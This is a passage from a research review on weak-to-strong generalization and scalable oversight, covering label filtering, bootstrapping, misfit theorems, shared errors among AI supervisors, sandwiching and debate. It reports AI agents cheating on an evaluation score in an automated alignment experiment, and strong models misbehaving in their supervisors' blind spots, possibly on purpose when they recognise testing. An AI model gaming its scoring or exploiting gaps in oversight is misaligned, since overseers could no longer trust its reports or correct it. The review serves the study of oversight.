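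EleutherAI found much less support for the confidence loss. It beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was too small to rule out chance. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's method had also made little difference for models of about this size. None of the changes EleutherAI tried helped consistently, so its researchers suggested that plain fine-tuning may already bring out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks. If so, some of the remaining gap comes from what the ceiling model learned from the correct labels, which no method of eliciting existing knowledge could recover.

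### Going up in smaller steps

A developer can also split a wide capability gap into smaller steps. In bootstrapping, a weak model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. OpenAI tried this on chess, with two intermediate models between the first supervisor and the final model. At each step, the latest model labelled 50,000 new puzzles for the next one.

On chess, bootstrapping improved the results most for the largest models. Accuracy levelled off as the gap widened under direct supervision, but kept rising with bootstrapping. The gains were small on the language tasks, and there were none in reward modelling. This fits the earlier results, because dividing a gap into smaller ones helps most when the method works better across small gaps, and chess was the only task on which the recovered share had fallen as the strong model grew.

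Bootstrapping also requires intermediate models. A developer whose new model is far ahead of the last one would have to train at least one in between. Mistakes made at an early step can pass to every later step.

EleutherAI repeated the process twice without a larger model, and neither round brought a consistent improvement. In each round, it had the trained strong model relabel its own training questions, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels.

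### Choosing which labels to use

Many later researchers have tried to identify the bad labels instead of training on all of them. OpenAI tried the obvious approach, keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but no longer helped at 70% to 80%. EleutherAI dropped the 10% of labels that disagreed most with a simple classifier trained on the strong model's internal activity, and got worse results than with no filter.

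For open-ended problems, agreement between models can be a better sign that an answer is correct. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, found that plain fine-tuning on weak labels worked poorly for school mathematics. They had the weak model and the strong model answer each question separately, and kept only the questions where the final answers matched. Two models are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number by chance, though they may if they share a misconception. When Gemma-2b supervised Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, this method scored 27 percentage points higher than plain fine-tuning. A second stage, in which the strong model learned from the supervisor's likely mistakes, added another 8.5 points.

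Lang and colleagues use the strong model's knowledge of its own limits:

1. The strong model answers questions from another dataset, for which the researchers have correct labels.
2. The researchers train it to predict whether it knows the answer to a question.
3. On the new task, if it puts the probability that it knows the answer above 0.8, its own answer becomes the label.
4. Otherwise, they use the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

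This beat plain fine-tuning and the confidence loss on all three datasets. The table gives the PGR for Qwen-14B. GPT-2 is the weaker supervisor.

| Dataset | Supervisor | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | GPT-2 | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| SciQ (science) | Qwen-1.8B | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 18% | 33% | 41% |
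| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 21% | 27% | 35% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 21% | 21% | 45% |

The selective method recovers less with the weaker supervisor on every dataset. On BoolQ with GPT-2, the strong model reaches 69%, against a ceiling of 90%.

Some of the improvement also comes from the extra correct labels rather than from the selection. Lang and colleagues tested this with the stronger supervisor by training the model to predict what it could answer correctly, without using those predictions to choose labels. This training alone produced about a third to three-quarters of the gain over plain fine-tuning.

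They conclude that a model's knowledge of its limits generalises across tasks and levels of difficulty, but the results for mathematics don't support this. When the model was trained only on science questions, its predictions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were no better than guessing. An overseer who used the method on an unfamiliar and harder kind of task could therefore replace weak labels with confident mistakes.

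### Learning when to trust the supervisor

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, judge the supervisor's reliability instead. The weak model first answers questions with known answers, and a small neural network learns to tell the right answers from the wrong ones using the weak model's internal activity. The network then scores the weak model's labels on new questions, and the strong model trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

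In one test, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights answered 53% of general-knowledge questions correctly. Training on its filtered labels raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 79.4% to 87.1%, while training on the same number of correct labels raised it to 87.0%. Unfiltered weak labels already raised it to 86.0%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the untrained strong model's score, which is a stricter test than OpenAI's PGR. By PGR, the large model would have "recovered" 78% of the gap before any training, because it started so far above its supervisor.

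The filter mattered more in chess. The smallest Qwen3 model found the best move only 7% of the time, but a 14-billion-parameter model trained on its filtered labels reached 44.1%. The larger model reached 38.1% when trained on unfiltered labels and 39.9% when trained on correct labels.

Weak labels beat correct ones mostly because of which puzzles the model studied. The filter had chosen the weakly labeled puzzles, while the comparison with correct labels used a random selection of the same size. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles and gave them the official answers, the model scored 43.6%. A chess program also rated some of the supervisor's "wrong" moves as stronger than the official ones. The supposed ceiling was therefore lower than the large model's real potential.

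The results were less encouraging for OLMo 2, another family of open models. Filtered chess labels from a supervisor with 1 billion weights were almost as useful as correct ones for a model of the same size, with a shortfall of 0.3 points. The shortfall grew to 11.7 points for a model with 7 billion weights and 13.0 points for one with 13 billion. A method that works with one family of models may not work as well with another, even on the same task.

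Filtering also made bootstrapping more effective. Going through intermediate Qwen3 models raised the largest model's chess score from 38.1% to 39.1% with unfiltered labels, and from 44.1% to 48.2% with filtered labels.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also offer a rule for deciding how many labels to keep. A developer checks a small sample of labels that score above some threshold. If a fraction *r* of *n* such labels are wrong, then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true error rate is no higher than

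*r* + √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*).

If 6 of 300 labels are wrong, the measured error rate *r* is 2%. At 95% confidence (*δ* = 0.05), the upper limit on the true error rate is about 9.1%. The developer can lower the threshold until this limit reaches the highest error rate they will accept. In a test where that rate was 10%, the rule kept 16% of the labels, and their true error rate was below 10%.

This gives the overseer a number to check before training. But the guarantee applies only to a threshold fixed in advance and to questions like those in the sample, and trying many thresholds weakens it. The guarantee also requires correct answers on the task itself, which people may not have for work beyond human ability.

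The trust network carried over from one multiple-choice test to another, but became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also relies on the supervisor's internal activity, which isn't available when the supervisor is a person. A developer could look for substitutes, such as a reviewer's past accuracy or the time they spent, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave human labels to future work.

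Filters tend to favour easy questions, as the trust network did in chess. Earlier experiments by OpenAI suggest why that could be a problem. The team trained models only on correct answers to easy puzzles. It judged difficulty by Elo score, a rating that can be used to calculate a given player's chance of solving a puzzle. The models improved on the average puzzle and on puzzles somewhat harder than those they were trained on. On puzzles rated 2,000 or above, they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. An overseer is needed for the hard cases, because people can check the easy ones themselves. A model's average score could rise even if its performance on the hard cases stayed the same or fell.

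Another approach does not use the supervisor's answers as labels at all. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, compare two weak models and train the strong one in the direction that separates them. For each possible next token, they calculate

target score = strong model's original score + *α* × (better weak model's score − worse weak model's score).

The subtraction cancels much of what the two weak models share, including limitations, and leaves what the better one has gained. The strong model then trains towards these targets on its own attempts at problems. Using weak models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion weights, the researchers raised an 8-billion-weight model's average on competition mathematics from 17.0% to 23.0%, although the better weak model scored only 14.9%. In programming, the gain was just over one percentage point. A specially trained 4-billion-weight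 model produced a much larger improvement in mathematics, but it was already far better at the task than the 8-billion-weight model, so this was not weak supervision.

### Methods chosen with the answers at hand

All of these experiments use correct labels to decide which methods work. OpenAI says it checked results against them many times while developing its methods, though it held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end. A real supervisor of a superhuman system could not check results this way. EleutherAI concludes that even if a model generalises in the right direction, somebody has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human labels.

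*Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 experiment that shows how much repeated scoring can achieve and why a high score may mislead. A Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a Qwen3 model with 4 billion on data from chat conversations. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Copies of Claude then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

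According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 shared a forum and had access to a server that evaluated their methods. Calculating performance gap recovered (PGR) requires the correct answers, so each score gave the agents a little information about those answers. The Decoder reports that the gains later vanished in production. Anthropic's technical account says that the agents cheated on the scoring in ways the researchers had not anticipated, and that designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck.

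The 0.97 is therefore better evidence that AI systems can optimise a measurable target than that weak supervision is nearly solved. It also suggests that researchers could try many more methods than before, but they will need new tasks, whose answers were not used in the search, to find out which methods work in general.

### From model supervisors to human ones

OpenAI identified two important differences between its experiments and the supervision of superhuman systems by people. Both probably make the results look too good.

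Future models may copy human errors more easily than the models in these experiments copied errors from weaker models, a problem called imitation saliency. Pre-training on human writing makes a large model good at predicting human mistakes, but nothing comparable teaches it to predict the mistakes of a small language model. In the experiments, larger models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did.

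With human labels, that advantage could disappear. If reviewers consistently approve programs with a subtle security flaw, a model may understand the flaw and still produce it, because that fits the labels better than writing secure programs. If the model imitates the reviewers perfectly, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is zero, and a superhuman model produces only human-level work. OpenAI suggested testing how serious this problem is by having people with limited knowledge, such as eight- or nine-year-olds, supervise the strongest available models.

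The other difference is pretraining leakage. Pretraining text contains many examples of people doing the test tasks well, sometimes in nearly the same form, so weak labels may only have to bring out what the strong model has already learned. There are no such examples of superhuman work. A system might instead acquire superhuman skills through reinforcement learning, and those skills could be harder to bring out with weak labels. This concern has become more pressing since 2023 because developers now train reasoning models extensively by rewarding answers that a machine can check.

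OpenAI did one small experiment that avoided this problem. It used AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to supervise two newer networks that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet identified 56.6% of the images correctly. The weaker of the newer networks reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and would have reached 63.7% with correct ones, a PGR of 58%. The stronger one reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and would have reached 74.9% with correct ones, a PGR of 42%. So weak labels can bring out knowledge that a model learned without human demonstrations. But the shortfall relative to correct labels grew from 3.0 points to 10.7 with the stronger network, and the task still used image categories that people had defined and could check.

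## Why weak labels work and when a wider gap breaks them

Training on weak labels rewards a strong model for agreeing with its supervisor, yet the strong model often ends up more accurate than the supervisor. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2023, mostly as theorems about models far simpler than the ones developers use. The theorems are still useful to an overseer because each depends on conditions that a capability jump could violate.

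### Labels that point to existing knowledge

OpenAI's explanation was elicitation, meaning the labels draw out knowledge the strong model already has from pre-training. Even labels with many mistakes can indicate which task people want done, as long as the mistakes don't consistently point to a different task.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem about small, two-layer reward models. Each task depends on one direction in a *d*-dimensional space. Pre-training has narrowed the direction down to a much smaller *s*-dimensional space, but the strong model still has to find it there. The weak model has already learned the direction approximately. When the strong model trains on the weak model's outputs, the number of examples it needs grows roughly as *s*^1.5, whatever the size of *d*. If *d* is 10,000 and *s* is 100, that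 is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants. Without the narrowing from pre-training, any method would need on the order of 10,000.

The theorem guarantees only that the strong model's error falls to a floor that depends on the weak model's error. It therefore shows that the strong model can match its supervisor on the task, but not that it can do better. The strong model also keeps its other abilities, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels can damage abilities that resemble the new one. This benefit relies partly on the strong model generating its own training examples, which it did not do in OpenAI's experiment. Awano and Suzuki tested their predictions only on synthetic data.

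Experiments on language models give more direct evidence for elicitation. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion weights with three strong models of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks. They trained each strong model on its supervisor's labels and, separately, on correct labels. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong and the model trained on correct labels got right, the model trained on the supervisor's labels scored 71.9%, although it cannot have learned those answers by imitating the supervisor.

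The weakly trained model still scored 42.2% on questions that only the supervisor got right. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the supervisor had and the strong model lacked. Some of it may be luck, since each question has two possible answers and an unsure model will often guess correctly.

If supervisors do pass on some knowledge, the strong ceiling, meaning the score of strong models trained on correct labels, isn't a true upper limit. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the weakly trained models 82.5% and the correctly trained ones 86.3%. A model that correctly answered every question that either the supervisor or the correctly trained model got right would have scored 89.2%. Weak training recovered 46% of the gap from the supervisors' score to the strong ceiling, but only 33% of the gap to 89.2%.

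### How disagreement can measure improvement

Elicitation explains why a strong model might improve on its labels, but not by how much. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) relate the size of the improvement to the misfit, which is how much the strong model still disagrees with the weak labels after training on them.

Suppose two identical crates weigh 10 kilograms each, and a supervisor estimates their weights as 13 and 11. The strong model can't tell the crates apart, so it must give the same answer for both. The answer closest to the labels is 12. The supervisor's average squared error is (3² + 1²) / 2 = 5, and the strong model's is 2² = 4. The strong model's answer differs from the supervisor's by 1 kilogram on each crate, so the misfit is 1, which equals the drop in error from 5 to 4.

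The general result is

strong model's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the strong model's error is at most 0.12. This requires four assumptions.

1. The task is to predict a number, and squared error measures the mistakes.
2. The functions that the strong model can learn form a convex set, meaning that if it can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. This holds when developers train only the last, linear layer of a network.
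3. One of those functions gives the right answer everywhere.
4. Training finds the function that fits the weak labels best across all possible data, not just across a sample.

The proof is geometric. Training picks the point in the convex set closest to the supervisor's labels, and the truth is another point in the same set. If moving the strong model's answers slightly towards the truth brought them closer to the labels, they would not have been the closest point. So the lines from the strong model's answers to the labels and to the truth meet at a right angle or a wider one. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, and rearranging gives the inequality.

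The assumptions about what the strong model can learn matter a great deal. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, derive a limit that doesn't need them:

strong model's error ≤ (√supervisor's error + √misfit)².

With the same figures of 0.20 and 0.08, the strong model's error could now be as high as 0.53. A disagreement of 0.08 may mean that the strong model has corrected its supervisor's mistakes or made new ones, and the size of the disagreement is not enough to tell which.

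Charikar and colleagues tested their inequality by predicting properties of molecules, using a standard-size BERT model and much smaller supervisors. The improvement was close to the misfit. But in the detailed results for one property, how readily a substance dissolves in fat, the strong model's error exceeded the inequality's limit by 0.04 to 0.17 with all eight supervisors. Real models meet the assumptions only approximately, so Charikar and colleagues have a second theorem with extra error terms. The supervisor with the lowest calculated limit still produced the most accurate strong model, so the inequality was useful for choosing between supervisors.

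When they also swapped the two models so that the better one supervised the worse one, the misfit measured how much accuracy was lost. The same thing happened without a swap when they cut the pre-training data from 20,000 examples to 1,250, because the eight-layer network had learned less useful features than the two-layer network supervising it. A larger model isn't necessarily stronger on every task, and an overseer who assumes it is will mistake its errors for corrections of the supervisor's labels.

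*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, which is closer to how most labels are used. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by averaging several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

### What stops the strong model from copying

If one crate has a scratch, a flexible enough model can learn to answer 13 for the scratched crate and 11 for the other. It then agrees with its supervisor perfectly, so the misfit is zero and the model is exactly as inaccurate as the supervisor. The same is true of any strong model that copies its labels exactly.

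More capable models can usually represent more patterns, including the pattern of their supervisor's mistakes, so a wider gap can weaken the guarantee. If the supervisor's error stays at 0.20 and a new model's misfit with the labels falls from 0.08 to 0.03, the limit on the model's error rises from 0.12 to 0.17. Yet the larger models in OpenAI's experiments copied fewer mistakes than the smaller ones, so something must have limited the copying.

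A shortage of labels may help keep a model from copying its supervisor's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies two linear models with the same capacity and training method, both trained until they can improve no further. The second model learns only from examples that the first has labelled. When there are fewer examples than weights, many settings of the weights fit the labels perfectly, and training finds the one with the smallest weights. That solution can't reproduce the first model exactly, and it may lose more of the first model's errors than of its useful knowledge.

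The second model does better than the first only if the number of labels is in an intermediate range. With too few labels, it learns too little about the task, and with too many, it also learns the errors in the labels. The range depends on how noisy the original data were and on how the variation in the inputs is spread across dimensions. In some cases there are two separate ranges, and the second model does no better than the first when the number of labels falls between them.

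Zeinalpour and Najafi then gave the second model more features. The filtering came from whichever was scarcer, labels or features. Extra labels helped when features were scarce, but eventually removed the benefit when labels were scarce. A sudden increase in the strong model's size would tend to make labels the scarce resource, so adding more of them can then remove the benefit. These results cover only linear models and models with a fixed random first layer. But Zeinalpour and Najafi cite Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who found in language models that too many labels from the supervising model eventually removed the gain, even across a wide capability gap.

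OpenAI found that stopping training early also limits copying. A strong model can filter out some random errors even without a special restraint. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for linear regression, where the strong model smooths away noise left over from the supervisor's own training.

The errors a strong model learns from its supervisor matter more than the number of errors the supervisor makes. Suppose one supervisor overestimates the first crate by 2 kilograms and underestimates the second by 2, while another overestimates both by 2. They are equally accurate, with an average squared error of 4. A strong model that treats the crates alike learns the right weight from the first supervisor but learns to overestimate by 2 kilograms from the second.

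Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version for linear models. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two situations, but the strong model's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In another example, with two supervisors, all the unlabelled data, including the supervisors' answers, are identical in both situations. The strong model learns best by giving more weight to the first supervisor in one situation and to the second in the other, but a developer cannot tell which situation applies from any amount of unlabelled data.

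A supervisor's good record with the last model is therefore weak evidence of how it will do with the next one, since the new model may filter out different errors. More encouragingly, Li and Cai also found that a limited number of correct labels can resolve the uncertainty. The number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on the size of the strong model's representation. If this carries over to large networks, which nobody has shown, checking a supervisor need not take more correct labels as the capability gap grows.

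### Errors that more training does not remove

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, calculated how the strong model's distance from the right answer changes during training. In their theorem, the upper limit on the squared distance falls over time towards

step-size term + 2*φ*² / *μ*².

Here *φ* measures the systematic error in the supervisor's training signal, and *μ* measures how strongly correct labels would pull the model towards the right answer. Training for longer changes neither the first term nor the last, but developers can shrink the first by adjusting the model's weights in smaller steps. Only a better supervisor reduces *φ*, and halving *φ* cuts the last term to a quarter.

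The formula is an upper limit, so it doesn't rule out the strong model doing better. In simulations, though, the model's error fell below the supervisor's, levelled off, and then slowly rose back towards it as the model learned the supervisor's mistakes.

If capability jumps and the supervisor does not change, *φ* does not change either. The new model could do much more with correct labels, but the supervisor's consistent mistakes limit it as before. A developer would see the model's agreement with the weak labels keep rising while its accuracy on a small set of trusted answers stalled or fell.

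### When pre-training has not gone far enough

Elicitation can work only if pre-training has produced something to elicit. In the theory of Yao and colleagues, a strong model that starts from random weights fails on a hard task even with correct labels, because the initial signal is too weak relative to the noise. Pre-training helps by starting the model close enough to the right direction for it to learn the rest from the labels. The theorem guarantees success only if the starting direction is within a certain angle of the right one, which ranges from 0.6 to 6.1 degrees depending on the type of network, but in simulations training succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away.

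The theory covers a network that responds to a single direction in its input, and it uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to stand in for pre-training. Yao and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on real language models. They took 154 saved copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from different points in pre-training, and trained each on reward-modelling labels from a supervisor with about 1 billion weights. The earliest copies, including the first 15 of Pythia, did badly. Later copies outperformed their supervisor, and eventually the scores fluctuated without rising further.

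Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition, but they also say the scores improved progressively after the early copies, so the change may have been less abrupt than the term implies. Either way, the same supervisor and method failed with one version of a model and worked with another.

One early indicator of success was how easily a simple linear classifier could read the relevant concept from the model's internal activity. For Pythia on harmlessness, this measure explained about 90% of the variation in weak-to-strong results, and it was generally a better guide than pre-training loss. However, the test favored this measure because the strong model was itself a linear layer on top of a frozen network, so the classifier and the strong model differed mainly in the labels they were trained on.

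This failure is fairly easy to see on a familiar task, because the strong model doesn't outperform its supervisor on trusted questions. More pre-training makes it less likely. The danger is greater for new skills that pre-training text hardly covers. On those skills, a model far ahead of its supervisor in general may still be equivalent to a copy saved early in pre-training. Yao and colleagues did not test mathematics or programming, so it is unclear how likely the failure is for those skills.

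### Confident mistakes in the supervisor's blind spots

A strong model can outperform its supervisor on average and still fail where the supervisor is least able to notice. Osooli and colleagues measured this on pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. Among the strong model's errors, they counted those where it was confidently wrong (it scored the better answer below 0.25) and the supervisor was unsure (it scored that answer between 0.25 and 0.75). They call these errors "blind-spot deception", although a confident mistake need not involve an intention to deceive.

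The table shows such cases as a share of all the strong model's errors. Each supervisor learned from human preferences through either plain fine-tuning or RLHF. Each strong model learned from its supervisor's labels through either plain fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

| Supervisor's training | Strong model's training | PKU-SafeRLHF data | HH-RLHF data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
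| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| RLHF | Fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| RLHF | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

Reinforcement learning produced a larger share than fine-tuning in all four comparisons. The supervisor's training had a less consistent effect. When the strong model was trained with reinforcement learning, an RLHF supervisor was far worse on one dataset and better on the other.

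Variation in the strong model's confidence was the best warning sign of blind-spot errors. Across the eight combinations, its rank correlation with the share of these errors was 0.93, and 0.89 without the extreme case of 45.7%. Variation doesn't fully explain the errors, since on the HH-RLHF data the largest share did not come with the widest variation. Osooli and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory because they had only eight results, all from Llama models and preferences about harmless behaviour. They compared training methods rather than gap sizes, so their results don't establish whether blind-spot errors increase as the gap widens.

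*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) describes experiments in which strong models misbehaved in areas that their weak supervisor did not know, and did so more as the capability gap widened. A stronger model knows more that its supervisor doesn't, so it has more opportunities to misbehave in this way, but that explained only a limited part of the increase. The pattern appeared even when the strong model had no access to the supervisor's confidence. The correctness of the labels alone seems to have been enough to indicate roughly what the supervisor knew.

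A plausible explanation is that training corrects bad behaviour consistently only where the labels are reliable, so the model behaves well in cases its supervisor can check and less well elsewhere. This can happen without any intent on the model's part, although a model that recognises when people are testing it could produce the same pattern on purpose.

This failure looks like success to the supervisor, because the work it can check keeps passing. To detect it, a developer has to get reliable answers in an area the supervisor couldn't judge, perhaps by paying for rare expertise or waiting to see how the work turns out. The developer then has to compare the model's behaviour there with its behaviour in familiar areas.

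### Supervisors that make the same mistakes

Developers often respond to a shortage of human supervision by using another AI model. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues measure the overlap by asking how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would lead one to expect:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

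Take two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because the extra 9 points of agreement are half of the 18 points possible. Both models are then wrong on 5.5% of the questions. If one model supervised the other by answering each question itself, it would miss 55% of the other's errors, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

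AI judges also give higher marks to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges assess 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without showing them the right answers. Models more similar to the judge got higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the small Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 41% to the Llama model's 51%.

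Strong models also seem to learn less when their errors resemble the supervisor's. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the correlation between similarity and gain across tasks was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 once Goel and colleagues adjusted for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Much of the apparent benefit of differing errors may therefore come from having a better supervisor.

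The most troubling result is that more capable language models overlap more in their mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with others in its group from different developers, and found this pattern on both sets of questions they used. The models are old by now and the questions were multiple choice, so the result may not hold for today's agents doing open-ended work.

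If it does hold, an overseer faces a tradeoff in choosing a supervisor after a capability jump. A supervisor almost as capable as the new model narrows the gap but may have the same blind spots. A weaker one makes more mistakes, though they may be more independent of the new model's. Agreement between the new model and a capable AI supervisor can rise because both are right more often or because they make the same mistakes, and the agreement rate doesn't show which. To test for shared mistakes, developers can give the AI supervisor earlier models' work in which human experts found errors and count how many of those errors it catches.

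### What the theory predicts about a sudden jump

None of the theorems includes a general measure of capability, such as Epoch's index, so they can't be used to predict what happens when the gap widens by a given number of points. Each describes one supervisor paired with one strong model. A much stronger model changes several quantities in the theorems at once, and these changes have opposing effects.

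| What matters in the theory | Likely effect of a capability jump | What a developer needs to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| How well the strong model represents the task | Helps, if pre-training covered the task | Some correct labels |
| How easily it can copy the supervisor's mistakes | Hurts, unless few labels or early stopping prevent it | The trained model and some correct labels |
| The supervisor's systematic errors | No change, so more of the new ability goes to waste | Correct labels |
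| Cases that only the strong model understands | Hurts, because there are more of them | Someone else who knows the answers |

These opposing effects may explain why, in OpenAI's experiments, the recovered share rose with the strong model's size on language tasks, fell in chess and stayed flat in reward modelling. But nobody could have used the theorems to predict these trends, because the necessary quantities can be measured only once the new model exists, and measuring most of them requires correct answers.

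The theory is more informative about which problems will remain. Improving the strong model doesn't reduce the supervisor's consistent mistakes, and it expands the area the supervisor can't check. A new model could therefore score better on average than the last one while a larger share of its remaining errors falls in that area. The evidence for this from language models is limited, and none of it comes from frontier systems, but the findings are consistent.

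A developer therefore shouldn't assume that the share of the gap recovered with the last model will carry over to a much stronger one. The new model needs its own test against trusted answers, including some from areas where the supervisor is weak. Even if the test takes only a few hundred answers, the supervisor won't be able to produce them without help after a large enough jump in capability.

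## Strengthening the supervisor with debate, critique and checkable work

Developers can also try to make the supervisor stronger. Most methods depend on work being easier to judge than to produce. Finding the prime factors of a very large number may take more computing power than anyone has, but checking an answer only requires multiplying the proposed factors together. If programs, proofs and research plans were like this, a supervisor with the right help could judge work they could never have done themselves.

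Language models seem to be somewhat better at judging answers than at producing them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave five models hard programming or logic problems. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems, and were correct 76% to 91% of the time when judging whether an answer was right. Approving every answer would have been correct only about as often as the models solved the problems, so the models did find some of the errors.

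The advantage depends on the claim, though. One example is enough to show that a program has a security flaw, but showing that it has none requires searching the whole program, which may be harder than writing it.

### Sandwiching

Researchers need to find out whether a form of help for the supervisor works before they depend on it. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test this, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people.

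1. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, using the form of help under test and no advice from experts.
3. The non-experts decide when they trust the results.
4. Experts score the results.

In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both good research and misinformation. Doctors look at the advice only at the end.

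*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* describes a simplified trial in which participants could get help only by chatting with the model. One group answered 100 specialised exam questions. Another had five minutes for each of 100 questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
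| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with its best prompt | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Chatting with the model closed about 55% of the gap between an unaided person and the experts on the exam questions, and 63% on the stories. But it also made people overconfident. Their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did. When the four voters' combined confidence was at its maximum of 99%, they were right only 81% of the time.

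The trial was easier than real supervision because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which tactics worked. In each group of five, Bowman and colleagues also left out one participant who had done extremely well without help. A larger problem for an overseer is that sandwiching requires experts who are better than the model. If a jump takes the model past every expert in a field, nobody can do the final scoring, so developers have to run these tests before the jump.

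### How debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a more demanding form of help.

1. Two copies of a strong model defend opposite answers to a question.
2. Over several rounds, each copy reads the other's arguments and attacks them.
3. A weaker judge, either a person or a model, reads the exchange and picks an answer.
4. If developers are using the debate for training, the winner gets the reward.

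Debate relies on the hope that lies are harder to defend than truths. A false answer usually conflicts with something the judge could check, and the opponent is capable enough to find and point out the conflict. The judge then has to settle one small point instead of the whole question.

Experimenters usually compare debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge answers alone. In the other, called consultancy, the researchers assign a single model an answer to argue for, and that answer is wrong half the time.

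*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging results. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges could not see. Each question had two possible answers, and each debater had three turns of up to 150 words. A program marked every quotation that really appeared in the story, so the judges knew which ones to trust.

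People answered 60% of the questions correctly alone, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. For model judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. When the researchers set aside the human judgements with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on them was 94%.

These judges lacked information rather than ability, and the program guaranteed that the evidence was genuine. After a capability jump, the supervisor may have every document and still not understand the argument.

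### When the judge can already see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, judged. On six of the sets, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge had the same material as the debaters.

Debate beat consultancy throughout, but it often did no better than having the judge answer alone. On text questions where the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, GPT-3.5 judged better with debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate, perhaps because it could not follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, but it was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge. Even when the debaters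 had an article that the judge lacked, giving the judge the article worked better than holding a debate.

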